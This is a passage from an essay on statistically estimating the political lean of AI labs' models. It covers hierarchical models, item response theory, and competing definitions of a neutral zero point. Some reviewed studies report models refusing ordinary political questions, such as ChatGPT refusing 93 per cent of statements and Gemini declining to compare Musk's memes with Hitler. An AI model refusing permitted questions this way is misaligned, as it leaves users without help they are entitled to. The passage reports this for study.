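Lab A's three releases typically differ from one another by 4 points, and this variation alone contributes 4/√3, or 2.3 points, to the standard error of the lab's average. Asking the same three releases more questions does not reduce that contribution. If a tester asks each release 1,000 questions and treats the 3,000 answers as independent, the calculation omits the variation between releases and gives a standard error of 40/√3,000, or 0.73 points. An average of −5 would then look like overwhelming evidence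 of a left lean.

| Questions per release | Releases | Standard error if all answers are independent | Standard error with release variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 reduces the real uncertainty by about a tenth of a point. Doubling the number of releases reduces it by 0.7. With Q questions per release, the pooling weight becomes

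weight = σ²_lab / (σ²_lab + σ²_release / n + σ²_answer / (n × Q))

and a tester can use it to plan an audit. For lab A, 1,000 questions give a weight of 0.73 and 10,000 give 0.75, while six releases with 1,000 questions each would give 0.85. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a formula of the same kind to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both.

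The number of topics also limits how precisely a test can estimate a lab's lean. If the lean varies across topics with a standard deviation of 6 points and the test covers eight topics, the choice of topics contributes a standard error of 6/√8, or about 2.1 points, to the estimate of the lab's lean on contested questions in general. Adding more questions on the same eight topics would not reduce this error.

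Even 0.73 is probably too optimistic. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that test prompts are often not independent, so ten rewordings of one question about the minimum wage contain much less information than ten separate questions. Repeating identical questions also has limited value. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 among repeated scores on the same item. With a correlation of 0.59, repeating every question indefinitely would be worth no more than having 1.7 times as many questions, and with 0.95, no more than 1.05 times as many.

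Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked models from Anthropic and Google to guess the coefficients of small statistical regressions. Averaging 20 guesses from one model was no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly the same each time. They also prove that if every guess shares a fixed bias, an analyst who treats the guesses as independent ends up "confidently wrong", because as guesses are added, the combined estimate settles on the truth plus the bias while the stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero. When estimating a lab's lean, the release effect is the shared error, since it is in every answer from that release.

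In that experiment the two vendors' errors were also correlated with each other. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found something similar when 16 models rated transcripts of maths lessons. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the error in predicting how much pupils learned, and the models shared much of the rest. In the lab equation, anything that all labs' models share goes into the question baselines and does not appear in the lab effects.

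The arithmetic also assumes that a lab's releases are independent draws. If a lab trains one model and sells it in three sizes, the three releases share training data and guidelines, so together they may provide little more information than one release. With enough data, an analyst could add a level for model generation between the lab and release levels. Otherwise, counting every size and update as an independent draw will make σ_release look too small and the lab effects too certain.

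### The present line-up and the next release

The standard error of 0.73 is reasonable if the goal is only to estimate the average lean of the three models that lab A sells today. All three are in the test, so there is no need to allow for release-to-release variation. The raw average of −5 is then the natural estimate, and more questions make it more precise.

The lab effect δⱼ measures the average lean around which a lab's releases vary, including releases it has not yet made. The lab's three current models are a small sample of those releases. An agency choosing a chatbot this month should look at the current models, preferably the one it plans to buy. An agency whose contract lets the vendor substitute newer models should consider the lab effect, as should anyone who says that a company "makes left-leaning AI".

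Predictions for the next release are even less certain, because that release will have its own release effect. For lab A, the prediction is −3.75 with a variance of 20, of which 4 comes from the uncertain lab effect and 16 from the new release effect. The standard deviation is therefore about 4.5 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −12.5 to +5. Lab B's interval runs from about −12 to +7. The chance that the next release will be left of the average lab is about 80 per cent for lab A and 70 per cent for lab B, even though both labs' current models average −5.

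These predictions depend on the lab's tendency staying constant. Labs change their methods often, unlike Jackman's polling firms, so a lab effect estimated from last year's releases may not reflect how the lab works now.

### Few labs

The example gave the two standard deviations, but in practice they have to be estimated from the data, and there are few big labs. With six labs, the estimate of the between-lab standard deviation rests on only five independent pieces of information (degrees of freedom). Even if the analyst knew each lab's effect exactly, the 95 per cent interval for σ_lab would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, so an estimate of 4 points would be compatible with true values from 2.5 to 9.8. With twenty labs, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.5 times the estimate. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes the same problem in benchmark data, where the error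 components have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom but the variance between systems has only one fewer than the number of systems.

This uncertainty feeds straight into the estimates for individual labs:

| True σ_lab | Lab A (three releases at −5) | Lab B (one release at −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −3.75 | −2.5 |
| 9.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 |

With so few labs, the prior for σ_lab will influence the results. Changing it can triple Lab B's estimate even when its model's answers stay the same. A prior concentrated on small values will shrink the labs' estimates towards one another, while a wide one will leave them close to the raw averages. No prior is neutral, so it is sensible to publish the results under several and to attribute any conclusion that holds under only one of them to that prior.

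### Agree or disagree

Many political tests record only whether a model agrees with a statement. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, suits such data because it models the probability of each answer. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) sets out its standard forms with language models as the examinees. For political questions, lean takes the place of ability and the right-leaning answer takes the place of the correct one:

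logit(p) = a × (θ − b)

Here p is the probability that a release gives the right-leaning answer, and θ is the release's lean. The question's difficulty, b, is the lean at which the two answers are equally likely. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates releases on either side of that point. Suppose b is 1. If a is 2, a release with a lean of 0 gives the right-leaning answer 12 per cent of the time, and one with a lean of 2 gives it 88 per cent of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 38 and 62 per cent, so it is much harder to tell the two releases apart from their answers. Claassen's simplest model of support for democracy is the case where a is 1 for every question.

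The hierarchical model defines θ as the sum of a lab effect and a release effect, with topic and test effects added where the data allow. The topic effect matters because the basic model assumes that, when all discriminations are positive, a release to the right of another is more likely to give the right-leaning answer on every question. Mistral Large's answers on policing and abortion do not fit that pattern well.

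This version also has many unknowns. With 20 releases and 100 questions, the analyst has to estimate 20 leans, 100 difficulties and 100 discriminations from 2,000 answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) fits this kind of model to logic problems and uses normal priors to keep the estimates stable when questions greatly outnumber respondents.

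Aldahoul and colleagues fitted one item response model to 40 language models and 16 US Supreme Court justices, using 1,749 cases. They told the language models to answer as a justice would and fixed the direction of the scale by placing the conservative Antonin Scalia on the positive side and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the negative. Every language model in the results fell to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. The analysis estimates a position for each language model but does not include a level for labs.

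Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, concentrated on refusals. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, such as whether government should put growth opportunities ahead of equality. They tested six models: ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model from Meta, and left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each that they trained themselves. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words, and another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or a refusal. One item response model then estimated the tendency to refuse, and a second estimated lean from the remaining answers.

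ChatGPT refused 93 per cent of the time and the ordinary Llama model 55 per cent. The four retrained versions refused between 0.4 and 13 per cent of the time. When the ordinary models did answer, they fell between their left and right versions. Wachter and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

The two-stage method is a good way to keep refusals from being counted as moderate answers, but the conclusion about lean is weaker. ChatGPT's lean score is based only on the 7 per cent of occasions when it took a position. Scoring between two deliberately slanted versions is also an easy test to pass, as Wachter and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say their tool measures bias relative to those baselines. They justify their sample size by counting 630 responses per statement, but these came from only six models, four of which they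 created themselves. That leaves one ordinary release from each of two labs for estimating differences between labs.

### Software for nested evaluation data

The UK AI Security Institute has published software that could fit most of the lab equation. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) observe that evaluation data are nested, for example with repeated answers grouped by question and questions by subject area. They criticise "flat" models, which ignore this structure, for exaggerating differences and producing overconfident conclusions. They mention developers as one possible source of variation between language models.

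In their first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47 per cent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 per cent of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the answers is about 78 per cent because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas. Similarly, if an audit included twelve releases from one lab and one from another, a plain average over releases would mostly describe the first lab, while a hierarchical model would give the two labs more equal influence on the overall level.

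The framework's prior for the spread between groups needs care when the groups are labs. In the example, the prior for the spread between subject areas puts 95 per cent of its probability below about 0.2 on the logit scale, yet the two areas turned out to be about 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior in estimating each area's score. A lab effect based on one or two releases would not have enough data to do this, so such a tight prior could shrink real differences between labs almost to zero.

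The other is Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing two language models, which counts them as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. In the worked example, lab A's 95 per cent interval runs from −7.7 to +0.2 and lab B's from −8.0 to +3.0, so the labs would count as equivalent. But lab B's interval is wide only because lab B has a single release, and the labs could differ by as much as about 5 points in one direction or 8 in the other. It is safer to calculate the distribution of the difference directly and to decide in advance how small a difference counts as none.

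*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a later comparison of four ways of calculating uncertainty, supports the general approach. It found that the methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates, which could lead to spurious differences between models. All of this work is about ability, where there is a correct answer.

### The nearest working instance

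The published analysis closest to the lab equation is about words, not politics. For Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, ten language models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, including how exciting, funny, masculine or morally relevant each word is. The models gave five ratings per word on each scale, for a total of 74.9 million. Kriegmair and Wulff wanted to know whether language models differ in how they judge particular things or only in a general habit of giving high or low ratings. They split each rating into an overall mean and four components:

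| Component | What it captures | Average share of variance | Counterpart in the lab equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | Differences between words on which the models agree | 32.1% | Question baseline |
| Bias | A model's tendency to rate all words high or low | 51% together with Residual | Lab and release effects combined |
| Idiosyncrasy | A model's own reaction to a particular word | 16.9% | Lab-by-topic effect, but for single models and single words |
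| Residual | Variation between repeats | See Bias | Noise |

Idiosyncrasy accounted for between 4.8 per cent of the variance in ratings of how positive a word is and 34 per cent in ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. Simulated ratings without any idiosyncrasy produced less than 0.033 per cent, so the method does not explain these results. Idiosyncrasy was also consistent within a model, as its unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other 13 than from those of other models. Bias was also substantial on the morality scale.

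If answers to contested questions follow the same pattern, a single lean score will miss much of what distinguishes the models. They may not, because rating the word "tax" is a different task from taking a position on taxes. The study also used only one set of instructions per scale, so it cannot show how much of a model's Bias or Idiosyncrasy would remain if the instructions were reworded.

It has no lab effect, and its data could hardly support one. The ten models come from eight organisations, and only Alibaba and OpenAI have two each. An analyst who added a lab level would have to estimate the variation between releases from those two pairs. Two pairs give only two degrees of freedom, so the 95 per cent interval for σ_release would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. Each pair is also a smaller and a larger model from the same family, which probably resemble each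 other more than two releases a year apart would.

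## Relative lean, absolute lean and the missing election result

However many releases and questions an audit includes, the lab equation cannot show how far a lab's models are from neutral. The proof is the same as for polls without an election result, with question baselines in place of true support. For any number c,

βᵢ + δⱼ = (βᵢ − c) + (δⱼ + c)

If an analyst adds 10 points to every lab effect and subtracts 10 from every baseline, every prediction stays the same. The gap between labs A and B also stays the same, because (δ_A + 10) − (δ_B + 10) = δ_A − δ_B. The data can therefore identify differences between labs but not how far any lab is from neutral.

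A lab's average score depends on the questions and the grader as well as on its models, so an average of −5 does not establish that the models themselves lean left, even though the grader's scale has a zero. A request for the best arguments for a higher minimum wage draws left-leaning text from any model that answers it properly, and a grader with a different idea of the middle would move every score. Both effects belong in the question baselines, but we cannot tell from the scores how much of the −5 they account for.

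The agree-or-disagree version of the model has the same problem, as Claassen's model of support for democracy did. It also has no fixed unit, because doubling all the leans and difficulties while halving the discriminations changes no prediction. An analyst can conclude that the gap between two labs is twice the gap between two others, but must compare the gaps with something outside the model to call either one large.

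Statistical software will still produce an estimate for each lab effect, because the model assumes that lab effects average zero, and the interval around the estimate may be narrow. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, points out that adding prior information to a model can make an estimate more precise even as the data contribute less to it. A narrow interval around a lab's absolute lean therefore doesn't show that the estimate came from the answers.

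### Three labs and a moving zero

Suppose models from three labs, X, Y and Z, average −12, −6 and +3 on the same test. If the analyst sets the average lab to zero and ignores partial pooling, each lab's estimate is its score minus the overall average of −5. If lab W, at −15, then replaces lab Z, the overall average falls to −11.

| Lab | Raw average | Estimate with X, Y and Z | Estimate with X, Y and W |
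|---|---|---|---|
| X | −12 | −7 | −1 |
| Y | −6 | −1 | +5 |
| Z | +3 | +8 | |
| W | −15 | | −4 |

Lab Y's estimated lean shifts from slightly left of zero to clearly right of it, although its models gave the same answers both times. The only estimate that doesn't change is the six-point gap between X and Y.

The estimates also depend on how the labs are weighted. If lab X had 70 per cent of all users, lab Y 20 per cent and lab Z 10 per cent, the user-weighted average would be −9.3, and lab Y would be 3.3 points to the right of it. The estimates would not change if every lab moved ten points to the right.

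### Why agreement between labs is weak evidence

The average lab is not necessarily neutral, even if competing companies train their models separately and the models end up close together. Their closeness suggests neutrality only if the labs' leans scatter independently around neutral. American polls came close to this over sixteen years, probably because pollsters could use election results to find their mistakes. Labs have no equivalent result to check against. They also train on much of the same web text, some of it written by other labs' models, and some labs train directly on a competitor's outputs, a practice known as distillation.

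Contested questions have no right answers, so researchers have mostly measured this dependence on tasks where they can identify mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, with three wrong options per question, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

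For a panel of models, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this kind of similarity into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli marked them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k models and an average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

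k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Forecasting is a closer parallel to political lean, because a forecast can be too high or too low. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated on average, by between 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging them would not have removed the bias. Spiro emphasises a correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, but this is partly because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is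 the same for all three models. For example, three models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

There is less evidence on opinions, but it is similar. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimates which of two opposing opinions each model favours. Across topics, most pairs of models had positively correlated biases, and the correlations were strongest between models from the same family. Hardy and Kim also found that their models' ratings of maths lessons agreed more with one another than with human experts' ratings.

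Similarity between models is easy to exaggerate, though. Earlier researchers had argued that language models answer open-ended prompts so uniformly that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that those researchers compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, although any two sensible answers to the same prompt will have much in common. Some extra similarity remained after Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their objection applies to politics too, since two models may both mention cost and choice in an answer about health care because the subject calls for it.

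Agreement between labs is a poor reason to think that the average lab is unbiased, though none of this shows that it is biased. The labs could all share a lean, and finding it would take outside information.

### Five candidate anchors

Researchers have proposed or used several kinds of outside information. Each would put zero somewhere different.

| Anchor | A lab has zero lean if its models |
|---|---|
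| National surveys | answer as the public does |
| Raters from both sides | get equal marks from both |
| Mirrored prompts | help both sides equally well |
| Expert consensus | state the facts as experts do |
| The base model | answer as they did before post-training |

### National surveys

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to measure language models against public opinion. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared each model's probabilities for the possible answers with the shares of Americans who chose them.

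Their measure of similarity takes account of the order of the answers. They number the N options from 1 to N and calculate the Wasserstein distance W, which is the average number of steps by which the model's answers would have to move to match the public's. The alignment on one question is then

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everybody in the survey says "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order would treat the two models as equally wrong.

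By this measure, each of 60 demographic groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. But a distance has no direction, so a model with a low score could be to the left or the right of the public. A low score can also reflect certainty instead of lean. If the public splits evenly on every yes-or-no question, a model that always puts all its probability on one answer scores 0.5, even if that answer is the left-wing one exactly half the time. One OpenAI model in the study, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, so some of its distance from the public was probably due to certainty. Measuring lean requires a signed difference, such as the model's average answer minus the public's, with the options ordered from left to right.

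That would fix zero at the average answer of one country's public in one year. A model could then lean left in the United States and right in Sweden, and its lean would change whenever public opinion moved, even if the lab had not changed the model. Santurkar and colleagues call their data a probe and warn against optimising for it, partly because closely matching some groups would mean repeating racist views. Yet in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), Santurkar said that models "should be more closely aligned", which shows how easily people can start treating a reference point as a target.

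### When people and models can share a scale

The survey anchor also assumes that an answer means the same thing whether it comes from a model or a person. Political scientists faced this problem when they tried to place voters and politicians on one left–right scale. Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) explain when such a shared scale is possible in a preliminary draft, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*

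Senators vote on bills and members of the public answer surveys, so the two groups may have no questions in common. In that case an analyst can move all the senators to the right, or spread them further apart, and adjust the difficulties and discriminations of the bills to match, without changing how well the model fits the public's answers. Each group then has its own zero and unit, so their positions can't be compared.

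Researchers get around this by asking survey respondents how they would vote on real bills. These bridging questions put voters and senators on the same scale, but only if a voter and a senator with the same politics are equally likely to say yes. Identical wording does not guarantee that, because survey respondents answer quickly, with little information and nothing at stake, while senators have staff to brief them and may vote for a bill because of the signal it sends. An analyst can check the assumption only with several bridging questions, by comparing a model that forces the questions to work the same way in both groups with one that lets them differ.

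Lewis and Tausanovitch ran that check on two published datasets, and the assumption failed in both. In the first, survey respondents had given their views on up to 27 Senate votes. The model correctly predicted 81 per cent of senators' votes on the bridging questions when it required the questions to work identically, and 88 per cent when it let them differ. In the second dataset, with 8,219 respondents and 629 elected officials, the figures were 82 and 88 per cent. Accepting the loss of fit in the first dataset would also mean accepting a shift of all the senators by half a standard deviation relative to the public, which could change which voters they seem closest to.

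Jessee (2016), in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites*, similarly concluded that the standard method's results can depend on modelling assumptions and the choice of data. Jessee therefore developed a technique for showing how much they do.

A chatbot probably resembles a survey respondent less than a senator does. Labs train models to avoid taking strong positions, so a model may rarely choose "strongly agree" whatever its lean. It may also combine views that people rarely hold together, as Mistral Large did on abortion and policing.

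Models and people can share an axis if they answer several of the same questions in the same format, and if those questions separate left from right in the same way in both groups. An audit can test the second condition. Wachter and colleagues mention that item response theory has a standard check for questions that work differently in different groups, such as families of language models. If people and models fail the check, an analyst can drop the people and still compare labs. The labs' models must still pass the check among themselves, but they are more likely to because they answer the questions under identical conditions.

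Another way to put two groups on the same scale is to have both rate the same things. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* connects 11,245 survey respondents from eighteen Latin American countries through their ratings of leaders known throughout the region, such as Fidel Castro and Barack Obama. Language models could rate the same leaders. The comparison would depend on whether Bolivians, Chileans and language models see Castro as equally left-wing.

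### Raters from both sides

A researcher can have people rate what models write instead of asking the models survey questions. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about research with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, describes a simple version of this method. The researchers showed models' answers on contested issues to a representative sample of Americans, asked whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the replies. A score of zero means that the raters, on average, saw no slant.

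Republicans saw more left-wing slant in the same models than Democrats did, so the average rating depends on who is on the panel. Suppose Republicans rate an answer −12 and Democrats rate it +8. The average is −2 if the panel is split evenly between the parties, and zero if 60 per cent of the panel are Democrats.

If Republican and Democratic raters disagreed only because they used the scale differently, calibration could remove the disagreement. Survey researchers calibrate ratings by having everyone rate the same short descriptions of imaginary politicians. *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning* applies this method to Americans' ratings of real politicians and parties, and concludes that differing use of the scale does not explain most of the variation. So calibration may not close the gap, and someone still has to decide how much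 weight to give each party's raters.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality by approval instead of perceived slant. The paper divides people by their position on the issue itself, for example whether abortion should be legal, and measures how much each side approves of an answer. Suppose a refusal gets 30 per cent approval from both sides, a summary of both positions gets 70 per cent from both, and a one-sided answer gets 80 per cent from one side and 40 per cent from the other. The refusal is perfectly balanced, but it cannot be the best answer because both sides prefer the summary.

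The formal definition has two steps. It first keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no alternative gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. From these it picks the answer y with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores:

y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to 200 prompts adapted from Reddit posts on 20 divisive issues. On every issue, at least one answer had high approval from both sides, usually one with a short paragraph for each position and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. On average, the two sides' approval of such answers differed by less than 5 percentage points, and people rated them less than 10 points below answers that argued for their own side.

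This gives an audit a usable zero, because the sign of s₁ − s₂ shows which way a lab leans. If liberals approve of a lab's answers more than conservatives do, the lab leans left by that standard. But if one side distrusts AI in general, it will mark down every lab's answers, which adds the same constant to every lab's gap and reintroduces c. Stray and colleagues raise this possibility, but the small gap for balanced answers suggests that it was not a serious problem among their raters.

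The anchor also depends on which answers the raters see. With eight answers per prompt, the best of them may be noticeably worse than the best possible answer. Approval also doesn't show that an answer is accurate, since a clear and polite answer can please both sides and still be wrong.

### Mirrored prompts

A tester can also ask for the same help for each side, such as an essay for a higher minimum wage and an essay against it. Zero on this measure means the two essays are equally good. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related standard called uniform neutrality, in which a system responds in much the same way whoever the user is.

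Mirrored prompts are attractive because nobody has to say where the centre of the minimum-wage debate is. A one-sided essay is the right response to a request for one, although a rater who saw only the essay would call it slanted. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting that experts helped to design, similarly treats neutrality as a property of the prompt and the response together. A response that faithfully carries out a directed request can therefore count as neutral, and a question with a loaded premise calls for a correction.

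The method assumes that the two prompts are mirror images. That is plausible for essays on the minimum wage but false for essays on whether vaccines cause autism, where one essay may be worse only because the evidence for its side is weaker. The method also assumes a fair grader. *AI's Political Architecture* criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for having their own models grade their bias tests, because a grader with the same lean as the model under test may not detect it. A model could also pass by refusing both requests, which would make it useless. Another might write equally good essays for both sides and still lean when a user asks what the minimum wage should be.

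Even "equally good" is ambiguous if a model does not start in the centre. Suppose that, on a scale from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right), a model scores −20 with no instructions, −80 when told to argue from the far left and +60 when told to argue from the far right. It moved 60 points to the left and 80 to the right, so it seems more willing to help the right. But it finished 20 points from the left end and 40 from the right end, so it seems to have served the left better. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) found this conflict in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, where they instructed models from seven labs to adopt various ideologies. They think it explains why earlier audits disagreed about which direction models follow more readily. A tester has to know where the centre is to choose between the two measures, although mirrored prompts were supposed to make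 that unnecessary.

### Expert consensus

When a question is factual, the best available evidence can set the zero point for measuring lean. Suppose a test has ten factual questions, and the accurate answer suits the left on seven of them and the right on three. If a grader scores each answer that suits the left −100 and each that suits the right +100, a model that answers every question accurately averages −40. Measured from the middle of the scale, that model leans heavily left. If expert answers set the zero point instead, −40 becomes the new zero, and a model that scores 0 on the original scale leans right because it has at least two facts wrong.

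Balance is the wrong standard for some questions. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in February 2024 Google's Gemini would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Fisher and colleagues add that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a system that always treats them equally may have to include misinformation.

But experts can anchor only part of a contested question. Economists can estimate how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not whether higher pay for other workers justifies those losses. Stray and colleagues deliberately excluded factual questions from their study, asking whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. Using expert consensus as the anchor also assumes that the consensus has no lean. People who believe that a profession is politically one-sided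 will dispute the use of its consensus as the zero point, and the models' answers cannot settle that dispute. An audit can at least score factual claims separately, so that accuracy does not count as lean.

### The model before post-training

The last candidate is the base model, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. Subtracting its answers from those of the finished assistant shows what the lab's raters and guidelines changed. The table gives Santurkar and colleagues' scores for how closely a base model and a tuned model from each of two labs align with two groups of Americans.

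| Model | Conservatives | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| OpenAI, text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| AI21, j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21, j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

Both labs' tuned models were relatively closer to liberals than their base models were, by 0.037 for OpenAI and 0.022 for AI21. Santurkar and colleagues thought that, across all the demographic groups, AI21's tuned model still behaved much like a base model, while OpenAI's did not. OpenAI's tuned models matched groups that resembled the mostly young, university-educated raters in an earlier OpenAI paper. That fits the idea that raters pass on their views, though OpenAI had not published who its current raters were.

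These differences are only a few hundredths, and the models are now very old, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for describing today's labs. A more basic weakness of this anchor is that each lab's zero is its own base model. Suppose lab A's base model and finished assistant both score −10, while lab B's base model scores 0 and its assistant scores −5. By this standard lab B leans left and lab A does not, although lab A's assistant is further left. This anchor can reverse the order of the labs because it adds a different constant to each lab's effect, whereas the other anchors add the same constant to all of them and so preserve the gaps.

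Comparing a model with its base model also treats the web text that the lab collected as neutral, including any slant from the lab's filtering. A base model's answers depend heavily on the text that comes before the question. An outside auditor needs access to the base model, which labs with closed models do not usually offer. The comparison is still useful for finding the stage of training at which a lean appeared.

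### A fact to find or a standard to choose

Since the anchors disagree, it matters whether one of them is correct. Fisher and colleagues argue that no neutral point exists. The only views between left and right are moderate ones, which are also political positions. A compromise on abortion, for example, is a policy with its own opponents. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values, such as tolerance. No one can verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

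They still think developers should try to be neutral. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to presenting every reasonable view. One of the eight applies to the whole market and requires only that different systems vary enough in their answers. A hierarchical model could check this without any anchor, because adding a constant to every lab's lean doesn't change the spread between labs, σ_lab. This also makes the check weak, because the labs could differ widely and still all be on one side of any centre a reader would accept.

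People who build tests often treat neutrality as a standard they choose. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses language models to judge encyclopedia articles, and its instructions to the graders include an eight-part definition of neutrality because the concept "admits many interpretations". *NewsBench* gives verdicts of "approximate neutrality" and does not claim that its standards are the only or best ones.

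Stray and colleagues come closest to treating neutrality as something to find. They show that, under mild assumptions, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both sides, and a survey can look for it. They also found that people who disagreed strongly about an issue often agreed about which answers to it were good, so the point of equal approval need not be one that nobody likes. Their definition also avoids Fisher and colleagues' argument about moderate views, because an answer can make the case for each side without recommending anything in between.

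Stray and colleagues chose to give both sides equal weight, and they acknowledge that others may prefer to weight approval by each side's numbers. On an issue that divides the public 90 to 10, the two rules could favour very different answers. They defend their choice on the grounds that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, so that people who disagree can still use the same source of information. They also accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy.

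Once people have agreed on a standard, a lab's distance from it is a fact that an audit can estimate, much as a mountain's height is a fact once surveyors have agreed on a sea level. The choice of standard needs to be justified, and the justification depends on the use. For example, a government department that serves everyone has good reason to care about approval from both sides, while a researcher studying the effects of post-training might sensibly start from the base model. Auditors who describe a lab as "left of neutral" should therefore state which standard they used as neutral, since the same lab could be left of the average American and right of the point where both sides approve equally.

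## Separating the lab from country, size, release date and language

An audit can measure the gap between two labs' models without an anchor, but the gap may have little to do with how either lab works. Each lab is based in one country and released models of certain sizes in certain months, and any of these factors could affect how its models lean. These possible causes are confounded, meaning that they vary together, so the data cannot show which of them matters.

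The table describes seven of the labs whose models Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*. Size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Lab | Country | Sizes tested (billions of parameters) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | United Arab Emirates | 7, 40 | Spring 2023 |
| Baichuan | China | 7, 13 | September 2023 |
| Databricks | United States | 132 | March 2024 |
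| Microsoft | United States | 4, 7, 14 | April to May 2024 |
| 01.AI | China | 6, 9, 34 | May 2024 |
| Alibaba | China | 7, 57, 72 | June 2024 |
| Mistral | France | 7 to over 100 | December 2023 to July 2024 |

Suppose Microsoft's models scored 5 points to the left of TII's. Microsoft's choices could be the cause, but so could the differences between American and Emirati society, the year between the releases, or the size of TII's larger model. Databricks has only one release in the test, so no analysis can separate the lab's effect from the effects of that model's size and release date.

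Size is easier to separate when a lab releases models in several sizes. Alibaba's models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters came out together, so the lab, country and release date can't explain a difference between them. An analyst can add size and date to the lab equation and estimate their effects mainly by comparing models from the same lab. Language is easier still because testers choose it and can put every question to every model in each language.

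### Labs within countries

A lab rarely moves country, so there is no equivalent comparison for nationality. Instead, an analyst can nest labs within countries, as the lab equation nests releases within labs:

lab effect = country effect + the lab's departure from its country's average

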